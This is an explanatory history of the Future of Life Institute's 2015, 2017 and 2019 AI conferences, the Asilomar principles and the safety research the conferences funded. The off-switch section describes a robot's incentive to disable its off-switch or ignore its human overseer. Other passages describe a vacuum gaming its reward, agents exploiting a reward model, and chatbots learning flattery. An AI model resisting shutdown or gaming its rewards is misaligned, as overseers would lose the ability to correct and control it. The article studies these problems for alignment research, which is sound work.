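# The Future of Life Institute's AI conferences after San Juan: Asilomar 2017 and Puerto Rico 2019

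## The 2015 San Juan conference, its grants and their first results

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on the large-scale risks of new technologies. It held conferences on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015; at Asilomar, California, in January 2017; and in Puerto Rico again in January 2019. The Asilomar meeting produced 23 principles on AI research, ethics and long-term risk. The 2019 meeting focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Both followed from the San Juan conference, which also raised the money for a round of research grants. The recipients presented their first results in the days before the main Asilomar conference.

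### San Juan, January 2015

The first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January. About 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics attended, according to *2015*, Conn's (2015) review of the institute's year. The organisers kept the press out and invoked the Chatham House rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not say who said it. The Future of Life Institute's version was stricter and barred people from sharing a talk or statement without the speaker's permission, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

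Four themes each had a review talk on the first morning and a three-hour session later. The economics session covered how to gain the benefits of AI without badly damaging the labour market. The session on human-level AI dealt with whether it would come, when, and by what route. The next session was about an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at that session. The last session covered law and ethics, including the problem that carmakers could face 16,000 lawsuits even if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 yearly deaths on US roads.

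The conference produced an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and a list of possible research topics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote up the list with input from the attendees in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and reported that the letter had over 8,000 signatures. Conn wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting and that essentially everyone present had signed the letter by the end. This is the organiser's own account, and the attendees had already agreed to spend a weekend on the subject.

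The near-term half of the list covers economics, law and ethics, and four ways a system can go wrong. Its makers may build it wrongly (verification), build the wrong thing (validity), leave it open to attack (security), or lose the means to correct it once it is running (control). The example for validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which dumps its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The long-term half concerns systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that the chance of such systems was not negligible, though they did not argue that it was high, and that this justified a modest research budget, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

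### The money

At the end of the conference Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI for a grant programme along these lines. FLI planned to spend about $6 million of it in the first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after seeing the applications, because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. The total of just under $7.2 million agrees with the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, which reports "about $7 million" for 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants. (The $11 million in the title is Musk's whole gift plus Open Philanthropy's share; FLI held back $4 million for later.) A later summary, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a lower figure of $6.5 million for 37 researchers. The $7 million was for awards that FLI planned to make over up to three years, so the lower figure may be what it paid.

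Open Philanthropy's money mattered more than its size suggests, because Musk required FLI to spend his evenly, on $2 million of proposals a year for three years, and any one- or two-year project would have left part of that budget unspent. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the round overall, but it found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first batch than FLI's estimate had implied. It also thought that pressure to keep budgets under $100,000 might have deterred some leading institutions, and that this might be part of why deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented. In hindsight that was a serious gap, since most of the AI progress that followed came from deep learning.

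### The grantees report, January 2017

FLI expected most projects to start by September 2015, so the projects had been running for a little over a year when the recipients gathered at Asilomar. The gathering began with a reception on 3 January, followed by two days of talks and panels (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). Viktoriya Krakovna, an FLI co-founder who also worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, then summarised the workshop for the main conference. Krakovna's *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* grouped the work into value learning, robust self-modification, anomaly detection, and governance.

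### Value learning

Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about as a goal for a machine. In value learning, the system instead infers what people want from their behaviour, judgements or feedback. The leading proposal was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error to maximise it. In the inverse version, the system infers the reward from behaviour.

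Take a machine that watches someone who, each week, either smokes or abstains. With made-up numbers, the inference goes like this:

1. The machine starts with two candidate rewards. Smoking is worth either +1 or −1 to this person, and abstaining is worth 0. Each candidate gets a probability of 50%.
2. It needs a rule that links reward to behaviour. The usual one is that people choose the better option most of the time and slip at random, with the probability of each option proportional to *e* raised to its reward. Someone who values smoking at +1 then smokes in 73% of weeks, and someone who values it at −1 in 27%.
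3. It watches. Every week with a cigarette multiplies the odds on the first candidate by 73/27, or about 2.7. After five such weeks the odds are roughly 148 to 1 that this person likes smoking.
4. It acts on the result, and helpfully buys more cigarettes.

But suppose the person wants to quit. Evans (2017) presented this case to the workshop in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*. The method fails at step 2 because people's mistakes are systematic rather than random. People overweight the near future, forget things, and plan only a few moves ahead. More observation does not help, because each further cigarette counts as more evidence for the wrong answer. Evans reported that the method can draw "arbitrarily mistaken inferences" from biased people, including in simple, uncontrived problems such as procrastination and temptation.

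Evans's solution was to build the bias into the rule. If the machine's candidates include a person who dislikes smoking but gives in when a cigarette is at hand, the five cigarettes are no longer enough to show whether the person likes smoking. Other behaviour, such as throwing the packet away, can then make one candidate more likely. In the cases Evans studied, the modified method could recover the true preferences, but somebody has to know which biases to include. Rohin Shah, who later worked on having the machine learn the biases too, told the podcast AXRP (2020) that specifying all of them by hand seemed "kind of rough". By then Shah had also dropped the original motivation, which was that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field) would behave as if maximising some fixed function, so people had to give it the right one.

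Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and the best-known advocate of the approach, had already proposed it at San Juan. There, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he conceded that people are "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed", but was encouraged by the vast record of human behaviour available to learn from. By 2017 the proposal was more definite. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) described a two-player game in which the robot aims to maximise a reward that only the human knows. In the best solutions, the robot has reason to ask questions before acting, and the human has reason to teach instead of just doing the task.

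The same set-up gives an answer to an old worry about off-switches. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its switch, since, in Russell's phrase, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". No survival instinct is needed. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, traced the incentive to the maximising of expected utility itself. Now make the robot unsure of the objective. It has an action in mind that, as far as it can tell, has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

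- Act at once, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switch itself off, for 0.
- Wait, and let the human decide. A human who knows the true value lets the good action through and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot does better by waiting because the human's decision gives it information, and free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. Russell presented it as a theorem that the robot has an interest in letting the human switch it off.

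How reassuring this result is depends on two conditions. First, the robot has to stay uncertain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, so its incentive to leave the switch alone fades as it learns. Second, the human has to be a fairly good judge. In the example, if the human makes the wrong call 40% of the time, waiting is worth no more than acting at once, and above that rate the robot does better by ignoring the human. Russell acknowledged both conditions and charted the robot's uncertainty against the human's error, with regions for desired, "incorrigible" and "non-functional" behaviour. Evans's problem therefore applies here too, because a robot with a poor model of human error will also misjudge when to defer.

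Paul Christiano, then at the AI company OpenAI, argued that developers will be tempted to skimp on safety if a safe version of an AI system is much less efficient than the ordinary version. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) therefore looked for a procedure that turns any AI technique that works into an aligned version with little loss of efficiency. A human expert trains a weak agent. The expert and the agent then work together, and think for longer, to reach better decisions than either would alone. Those decisions are used to train a stronger agent, and the cycle repeats. The paper was a research plan and identified its own gaps. In every round, the expert and agent together must remain more capable than the agent they are training, and must remain aligned.

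Learning from human feedback did become routine, though in a simpler form than any of these. Chatbot developers have people compare answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and train the chatbot against that model. Evans's objection applies there too, since people sometimes prefer an answer because it flatters them.

### Safe self-modification

A system that rewrites itself could lose its safety properties. The grantees disagreed about whether to prevent this by proof or by testing.

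In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) tried a proof-based approach in a toy grid world whose robots can inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. In their agent, a sophisticated, untrusted program suggests an action along with a proof that the action is no worse than a default. A small, trusted program checks the proof and outputs the suggested action if the proof holds, or the default if it does not.

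This agent runs into difficulty when it wants to build a successor of the same design. It knows that the successor will take only actions the successor has proved safe. To trust the successor, it must get from "there is a proof that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, blocks this step. If a formal system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can already prove X. A system that had this rule for every X could therefore prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. One partial workaround is a series of systems in which system 100 trusts only system 99, which trusts only system 98, and so on until no lower system is left. Another makes the level a variable instead of a fixed number.

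These workarounds existed on paper, and the grant was to find out how hard they are to implement, which turned out to be harder than expected. Kumar and Fallenstein had a partial proof that their design was correct. They estimated that the whole agent, built for a toy world, would take four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. They warned that proofs about real AI systems were premature because nobody could yet specify what to prove.

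*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) does not rely on proofs. It proposes that changes to the system should be small, additive, tentative at first, rated according to experience, and reversible. This avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, but a change that has done no harm so far may still do harm in a new situation. The system's ethical constraints also have to settle before it becomes able to stop someone from pressing the off-switch, because after that a failed test comes too late to act on.

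### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A standard image classifier assigns every picture to one of the categories it was trained on, even if the picture shows something that fits none of them. Thomas Dietterich's group at Oregon State University wanted classifiers to raise an alarm in such cases. In *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017) first tested an existing technique, conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Ideally, it would return an empty set for a new kind of object. They trained a neural network on cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans, then showed it mushrooms. They also held back whole classes from standard data sets, including one of handwritten digits. They concluded that the technique could not reliably detect new kinds of object. They then compared eight anomaly-detection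 algorithms on 25,685 test sets and found that one called Isolation Forest performed slightly better than the rest.

Percy Liang of Stanford questioned the usual measure of success, average error. A system that fails on only 1% of cases scores well by this measure, but an adversary, or the system's own search for high scores, can steer it into that 1%. In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017) proposed models that either answer correctly or reply "don't know". As a shortcut, they picked two models at random from all those that fit the training data, and answered only where the two agreed. The guarantee assumes that some model in the family makes no errors, which is a strong assumption outside simple problems, and they ended by asking whether they could weaken it.

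The problem remained open after the grant ended. Seven years later, Dietterich (2024) gave a progress report on it in *AI in Open Worlds*, with anomaly detection for deep networks among the main topics.

### Governance

The fourth line of work was about institutions. Heather Roff studied "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, a phrase that governments had taken up at the United Nations without agreeing on what it meant. Her grant paid for a briefing to delegates in Geneva, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), which based the idea on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not exercising that control. The second premise matters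 more, because it rules out systems that keep a human in place only as a formality.

Peter Asaro discussed liability. Existing law is hard to apply to a machine whose makers could not predict what it would do and which is not itself a legal person, so a victim may find nobody to hold responsible. Bostrom, whose strategic research centre at Oxford had received $1.5 million of the grant money, discussed the most distant case, superintelligence. A month before the workshop, he, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn had released a working paper on the criteria that any policy for developing it should meet, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*. Krakovna summarized the paper's criteria as efficiency, coordination and the common good.

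## The Asilomar conference of January 2017 and its 23 principles

The main conference opened on the evening of 5 January 2017, just as the grantees' workshop ended, and closed at lunchtime on 8 January. FLI billed it as a sequel to San Juan and kept close to the original programme, with one session each on economics, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law and ethics, in the same order. The session titles barely changed, with "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" becoming "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo and Stuart Russell gave opening talks at both conferences. All seven members of the organising committee had served on the eleven-member committee that FLI listed for 2015. The other four members in 2015 included the three founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who all still spoke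 at the 2017 conference.

The meeting was about twice as large as the first, with more than 150 names on the attendance list published by Conn, compared with about 80 people in San Juan. More heads of large companies and laboratories appeared on stage. Eric Schmidt of Google, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined Musk and Hassabis, who had both spoken in 2015. The law session now had three panels, with people from the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch, the United Nations and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

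In 2015, the session on the intelligence explosion had included the question of what to do now to improve the odds of a good outcome. In 2017 that question had its own panel, on the technical research agenda, with six researchers including Legg and OpenAI's Dario Amodei. San Juan had ended with a letter calling for research, but at Asilomar FLI asked attendees to agree on how the world should develop and use AI. An informal promise of confidentiality, the "FrieNDA", covered the talks. FLI posted them online only with the speaker's approval, but expected to post almost all of them.

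### A respectable subject

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attended the conference and published his impressions a month later in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. He reported that most of the economists there thought automation was already putting people out of work. One of them responded to the usual argument that new machines have always created new work by noting that the stirrup and the railway both increased the number of horses, but the car then reduced it. Past inventions therefore don't show whether AI will create jobs, because its effect on workers may be more like the car's effect on horses.

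Alexander described the conference as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". The audience particularly liked a talk that urged researchers to stop treating the topic as taboo. The speaker told of a postdoc who worked on AI safety in secret, for fear of what the professor would think, and later learned that the professor was secretly doing the same. A public meeting helps people who already share this interest find each other. Alexander thought the mixed programme helped too, because sceptics could tell their friends they were going for the sessions on jobs and then also attend an afternoon on superintelligence. Well-known researchers who publicly doubted that superintelligence was a concern came, and heard other well-known people win applause for safety research.

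Alexander wrote that the conference made it common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Someone who sees a room full of colleagues clapping learns that it is safe to support the subject, but not how many of them actually support it.

Alexander also noticed that the attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to reach it gains a large advantage, both will probably skip safety testing, and avoiding this between countries takes cooperation. Some attendees had good connections in their own governments but realised they had nothing comparable among AI researchers in China and Russia. Alexander ended up asking his blog's readers for introductions. Andrew Ng of Baidu was the only speaker on the programme from a Chinese company.

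### The echo of 1975

Asilomar is famous for an earlier meeting on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts its history. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues proposed putting material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common human gut bacterium. Other scientists worried about what might escape from such experiments. In 1974 a committee led by Berg called on researchers to halt the work until they understood the hazards better, and researchers complied. About 140 scientists then met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how work could resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

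Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, that he suspected people would within a decade rank the AI meeting alongside the 1975 one. Both meetings brought invited experts to Asilomar, and Stilgoe points out in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that in 1975, too, the researchers whom the rules would govern set the agenda.

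The geneticists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had already stopped work and needed an agreement to start again. They were dealing with one technique and one kind of hazard, and a funding agency could withhold money from anyone who ignored the result. Nobody had paused AI research in 2017. The 2017 conference covered subjects from parole software to superintelligence, and much of the leading work took place in companies that did not depend on public grants. Berg credited the success of 1975 to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. When many of the organisers met again in 2000, they and the other attendees concluded that the model no longer suited even biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had given scientists too many conflicts of interest. That concern applies at least as much to the 2017 meeting, which had so many company heads on stage.

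### From reports to a vote

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers and attendees arrived at the principles:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. They reduced the list to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and simplifying.
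3. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions. The organisers then revised the set substantially.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised set. They improved some principles, added several, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
5. FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of participants.

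Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who took part, saw the reliance on earlier work as a strength. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that Stanford, the engineering body IEEE and the White House had issued their own lists, and that FLI had produced "something like a meta-analysis" of them. The fourth step was the liveliest, though the mood varied by table. At Alexander's table, a Harvard professor calmly led everyone to what seemed, in hindsight, the obvious answer. His friends at other tables reported reactions from eye-rolling to strong emotion, and by one account some tables "did everything short of come to blows".

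Under the 90% rule, 11 people in a vote of 100 can block a draft that the other 89 support, while 10 cannot. This makes it risky to add detail, because each addition may lose different supporters. Suppose 97 of the 100 support a plain statement that laboratories should cooperate on safety. Adding a duty to share test results would lose 6 of them, and adding outside inspections would lose 6 others. With either addition alone, the draft would pass with 91 votes, but with both it would have 85 and fail.

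Those figures are invented, but the rule probably did favour general wording, as did the earlier search for overlaps. It still allowed some detail. Under Principle 8, for example, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The versions that failed would be the best evidence of the rule's effect, but FLI's account omits them, along with the first list and the number of people who voted. If only 100 of some 150 attendees answered the final survey, 90 votes in favour would represent 60% of attendees.

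### The text

By 31 January more than 1,500 people had signed, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three groups:

- **Research issues (1 to 5):** the goal of beneficial AI, funding for research on beneficial use, contact between researchers and policy-makers, a cooperative research culture, and avoiding races that erode safety.
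- **Ethics and values (6 to 18):** safety, explanations of harm and of judicial decisions, the responsibility of designers, alignment with human values, dignity and rights, privacy and liberty, shared benefits and prosperity, human control, respect for civic processes, and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
- **Longer-term issues (19 to 23):** caution about the limits of AI, its importance, catastrophic risks, self-improving systems, and superintelligence for the common good.

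Some of the principles' text came almost directly from the conference programme. Principle 2 includes four sample research questions, and three of them closely match questions printed above the sessions, such as how to grow prosperity through automation while people keep their income and purpose. The fourth question is which values AI should align with, and what legal and ethical status it should have.

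Nearly all the principles use the word "should". Only three use "must", and two of those, on catastrophic risks and self-improvement, are in the longer-term group. The firmest language therefore mostly concerns the most distant problems. Few of the principles make clear who has to act.

Principle 5 states that "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It doesn't specify which standards, since AI had no formal ones, or whether cooperating means sharing test results, delaying a release or just talking. The larger gap is that it gives no guidance to a team whose rival doesn't cooperate. A team that spends six months on testing may lose to a competitor that spends none. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the AI professor Susan Craw said that cooperation would be hard to police except by people accepting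 the principle. Lin thought that a shared culture had to come first, and that AI was badly placed to develop one. Doctors and lawyers have licences and required training, but anyone who can write code can work on AI.

Under principle 10, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". This standard is very demanding, because nobody could give such an assurance for humanity's values in general. Days earlier, the grantees had discussed how a machine could misread the wishes of even a single smoker. It is also unclear whose values count. Yampolskiy noted that people disagree about values and that even shared values change over time. Lin complained that attendees had talked a great deal about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values were; the omission matters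 because a system perfectly aligned with bad values would be a terrible technology.

In *Toby Walsh Interview* (Conn, 2017), Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, said he would delete the word "highly" from the value alignment principle. He argued that value alignment was already a problem for "stupid AI systems", such as Tay, a chatbot that produced racist messages, and a sentencing tool that he said discriminated against black people. Walsh found this hopeful because solutions for simple systems might become part of the solutions for more intelligent ones.

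Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself. It does not define those measures or who would impose them, and the grantees working on self-modification had just shown how far they were from either proofs or reliable tests. The principle is also limited to systems "designed to" improve or replicate themselves. Read literally, it would not cover a system built for another purpose, such as writing software, that turned out to be able to improve its own code.

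Under principle 23, superintelligence should be developed only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of everyone, not just one state or organisation. This limits the purpose of development but not who does it, so a single company could build superintelligence in secret and still claim to be acting for all humanity. Lin called the principle perhaps the most ambitious of the 23 and expected every group to offer its own ethics as the shared ones. FLI later published articles on individual principles to encourage debate. The list in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* covers 13 of them, but not 22 or 23.

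### Does planning for superintelligence distract from nearer harms?

Principle 19 is advice to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI, because there is no consensus. It is one-sided, since there is no matching caution against assuming that AI will become very powerful. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that this one bothered him. As a scientist, he could hardly support unjustified assumptions, but he thought the principle implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He was far more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI to kill people.

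Weld also doubted that intelligence was the right measure of danger. An automated trading system at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's much more intelligent Go program, could not hurt anyone. He thought the danger depended on how much a system could do without a human stepping in. He wished the conference had spent more time on narrow systems like the trading program and on getting them to explain what they had learned. Alexander's account differs slightly, because he remembered the opacity of machine learning as a recurring theme. Perhaps people discussed the problem more than the techniques for solving it.

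Yampolskiy, in his own interview, defended principle 19 by comparison with cryptography, where people design for the worst case. He argued that AI safety researchers should likewise assume that AI will become "maximally capable", and that if they are wrong, "we will still be in great shape". This is a good argument if preparation takes few resources. But Weld's objection was that it uses up attention that other problems need, and Yampolskiy did not address this. The principle has no date in it, however, so Weld was objecting more to an implication than to the text. AI has since passed many of the limits that people expected in 2017, which supports the caution but does not settle how to divide attention between present and future harms.

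Principle 21, that people must plan for AI risks and reduce them in proportion to "their expected impact", raises a similar difficulty. Lin imagined a catastrophe with a probability of only 0.000001%. If it killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people then alive, the expected number of deaths would be 75, which is serious but manageable. If the calculation also includes a trillion people who would otherwise have lived in the future, the figure rises to about 10,000, and with larger assumed populations it can outweigh almost any other concern. Lin concluded that the calculation should be distrusted when probabilities are tiny, while Yampolskiy took it as a reason to put extinction risks first.

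### Platitudes, enforcement and who was in the room

Alexander described most of the principles as "generic platitudes" and compared the debate over them to hallucinating in a sensory deprivation tank. *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (Stilgoe and Maynard, 2017) called them "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". However, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the conference's organisers, told Gizmodo that FLI hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools and didn't just make them stronger and faster. That is a reasonable aim for a first document, but it means that two companies with opposite policies can both sign the principles in good faith.

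Weld and Walsh complained instead that many of the principles were not really about AI. Weld said they would still hold if "artificial intelligence" were replaced with biotechnology or pesticides. He also disliked that the list gave every principle equal weight. While some critics thought the list was too vague, Walsh worried that parts of it were too specific to the problems of 2017. He wanted fewer and more general principles, which, like the US Constitution, would have a better chance of still applying in 50 or 100 years.

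The principles had no means of enforcement, and Gizmodo noted that they had no provision for updates either. The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented them only as material for discussion and "aspirational goals". Lin argued that norms can work without penalties, citing the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, he said, still followed because it feared global condemnation. The comparison is weaker for AI, because outsiders can find a landmine but may never learn that a company cut its safety tests short. Weld saw the same weakness in principle 18, on the arms race in autonomous weapons, because each side can say that it is only improving its accuracy and that the other side should relax.

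Aguirre also defended the choice of participants. He said FLI wanted to involve a diverse set of people but ground the process in the knowledge of developers, who understand what AI systems can do and where they may be going. This argument is strong for principles like 6, on safety, where technical knowledge determines what is possible, but much weaker for the question of whose values AI should serve, which Lin thought technologists were uncomfortable confronting. Stilgoe and Maynard, who had attended the conference himself, wanted a wider public debate. FLI later had both of them on its podcast, in *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017).

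Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had been at San Juan but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected that the transparency principles covered only harm and judicial decisions. Advanced AI might influence people too subtly for them to notice, so he wanted developers to disclose what every advanced system was for and how it worked. Otherwise, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities in the other principles fairly.

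Hibbard expected the objection that disclosure would help criminals build dangerous AI. He answered that algorithms gave only a short lead, that data was the real barrier, and that governments could find hidden projects by their heavy use of processors, electricity and network capacity. He thought that he or his co-authors on an earlier article about transparency could have argued for such a principle at Asilomar. The 90% threshold applied only to agreement among the people FLI had invited.

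## The Beneficial AGI conference in Puerto Rico, January 2019

FLI's third AI conference ran from 4 to 7 January 2019, after a workshop that opened with a reception on 2 January. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, explained why it had a new subject. So many groups had sprung up to make present and near-future AI safe that FLI now wanted to look further ahead, to AGI. It also wanted to discuss what a good future with AGI would look like, as well as how to avoid a bad one. (SingularityNET later organised a separate event with a similar name, the Beneficial AGI Summit, whose 2025 edition Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025) reviewed.)

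This division of labour was sensible if the new groups had the near term covered. Dan Weld had wanted Asilomar to spend more time on narrow systems, and the Puerto Rico conference spent even less on them. FLI did schedule a half-hour debate on whether near-term and long-term safety work help each other or compete.

### Programme and participants

Three themes replaced the four of 2015 and 2017. The first was "destination", FLI's word for the kind of future with AGI that people should aim for. The others were technical safety and strategy, with strategy covering most of what remained of law and policy. Economics shrank from a three-hour session to a 40-minute panel on a more extreme question. The panel assumed that AGI had made everyone unemployable, and asked what could replace the income, influence, friends and meaning that jobs provide.

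The attendees also changed, and in 2019 there were plenty of people who could do the technical work but few who could commit a large AI company to anything. Conn's page on the 2017 meeting names Elon Musk, Larry Page, Eric Schmidt, Sam Altman and all three founders of DeepMind. None of them is among the roughly 135 people listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019). Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn was the best-known company head who came back. DeepMind still had 14 employees there, mostly researchers, and about a dozen of the participants were doctoral students, several of them working on AI safety. On the last morning, FLI asked a panel of young researchers to say what the field should do next.

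At Asilomar, Scott Alexander had noticed that the attendees had few contacts among Chinese AI researchers. The 2019 conference included six participants from Tencent, Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, along with the head of the Berggruen Institute's Beijing centre and the founder of a Chinese AI training company. Five of these eight spoke on panels. The eight made up only about 6% of the participants, and three were legal and policy researchers from one company, but this was a real improvement on 2017.

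### Destination

At Asilomar, FLI had surveyed attendees to find statements that nearly everyone could accept. In 2019 it surveyed them again and built five panels on the questions that divided them most:

- Should we build superintelligence?
- What should happen to humans?
- Who or what should be in control?
- Would we prefer AGI to be conscious?
- What goal should civilisation strive for?

FLI posted recordings of all five panels, but its conference page has no figures from the survey and no slides or video of the talk that summarised the polls. It is therefore unclear whether people split evenly on these questions or a small minority dissented. Four of the panels lasted 20 minutes each and the last had 30, so a speaker had time to state a position and perhaps reply once.

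Two of the 2019 questions concerned subjects on which the Asilomar attendees had officially agreed. Under the 2017 principles, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, and superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". Two years later, control and the goals of civilisation were among the most divisive subjects FLI could find. The attendees were not all the same people, and the 2019 questions concerned a much more distant future. Still, these divisions are what one would expect if the 90% rule had favoured wording general enough to hide disagreements.

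The superintelligence panel also discussed whether to develop superintelligence at all, whereas the principles had only set conditions for developing it. FLI would later call for a prohibition. The panellists included Tiejun Huang, chair of Peking University's computer science department. That morning, Tse (2019) had shown slides on Chinese views of AGI that quoted Huang's reaction to an earlier FLI open letter. Huang expected AGI, "optimistically speaking", within about 15 to 30 years.

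Answering "no" is difficult because human-level AI would be worth so much. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, put its present value at about $13,500 trillion. Any such number is a guess, but even a hundredth of it would have exceeded the world's economic output for 2019. A developer who holds back on principle leaves that money to somebody else, so a "no" would need a way to bind everyone.

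The answer to the question about consciousness affects the answers to the others. If AGI can suffer, then owning it, copying it and switching it off all become moral problems, which is a reason to prefer machines that feel nothing. But if such machines eventually replace people, there could be nobody left to enjoy what they achieve. So whether someone wants AGI to be conscious may depend on whether they expect humans to stay in charge or AGI to succeed them.

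FLI had already tried to include non-experts in this conversation. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked the public for their views on the future of AI, arguing that a future meant to benefit as many people as possible should include as many voices as possible. The 2019 survey went only to the people FLI had invited.

### Technical safety: how to judge what you can't check

Much of the 2017 work on value learning was about how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. By 2019 several researchers were more worried about a later stage, when people can no longer tell whether a machine's work is any good. Amanda Askell of OpenAI summarized this concern at the workshop as the claim that human feedback does not scale. In *Technical Workshop Summary*, Krueger (2019) presented the proposed remedies to the main conference, using the example of a city that wants to know whether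 a new traffic system would be safer and cheaper than its present one. If an AI system answers yes, a person who is not a traffic engineer needs some way to decide whether to reward that answer.

Amplification grew out of the scheme that Paul Christiano had presented in 2017. The person breaks the question into smaller ones that AI helpers can answer, such as how many crashes the present system causes, how many the new one would cause, and what the new one would cost to run. The person then combines the answers. This works only if the question can be divided cleanly and the helpers answer the smaller questions correctly.

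In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Suppose one claims that the new system will halve the number of crashes, and the other replies that the estimate leaves out cyclists. The judge only has to check the point about cyclists, not redo the whole analysis. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. That may well be true of an omission like this, but it is less obvious when an error is spread across a thousand steps or the judge is easily charmed. Askell was also working on how to find and train good judges, which suggests that the human judge was a weak point in the design.

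Jan Leike of DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, which extends the training on human feedback that chatbot developers later adopted. Agents trained on easier tasks help people give feedback on harder ones. The city might first train one agent to predict crashes and another to estimate costs, then use both to score a third agent's designs. But a flaw in the crash predictor can then lead to flawed designs, because training rewards the third agent for exploiting it. Developers now routinely use AI models to criticise and grade other models' answers during training, which is a simple version of these ideas.

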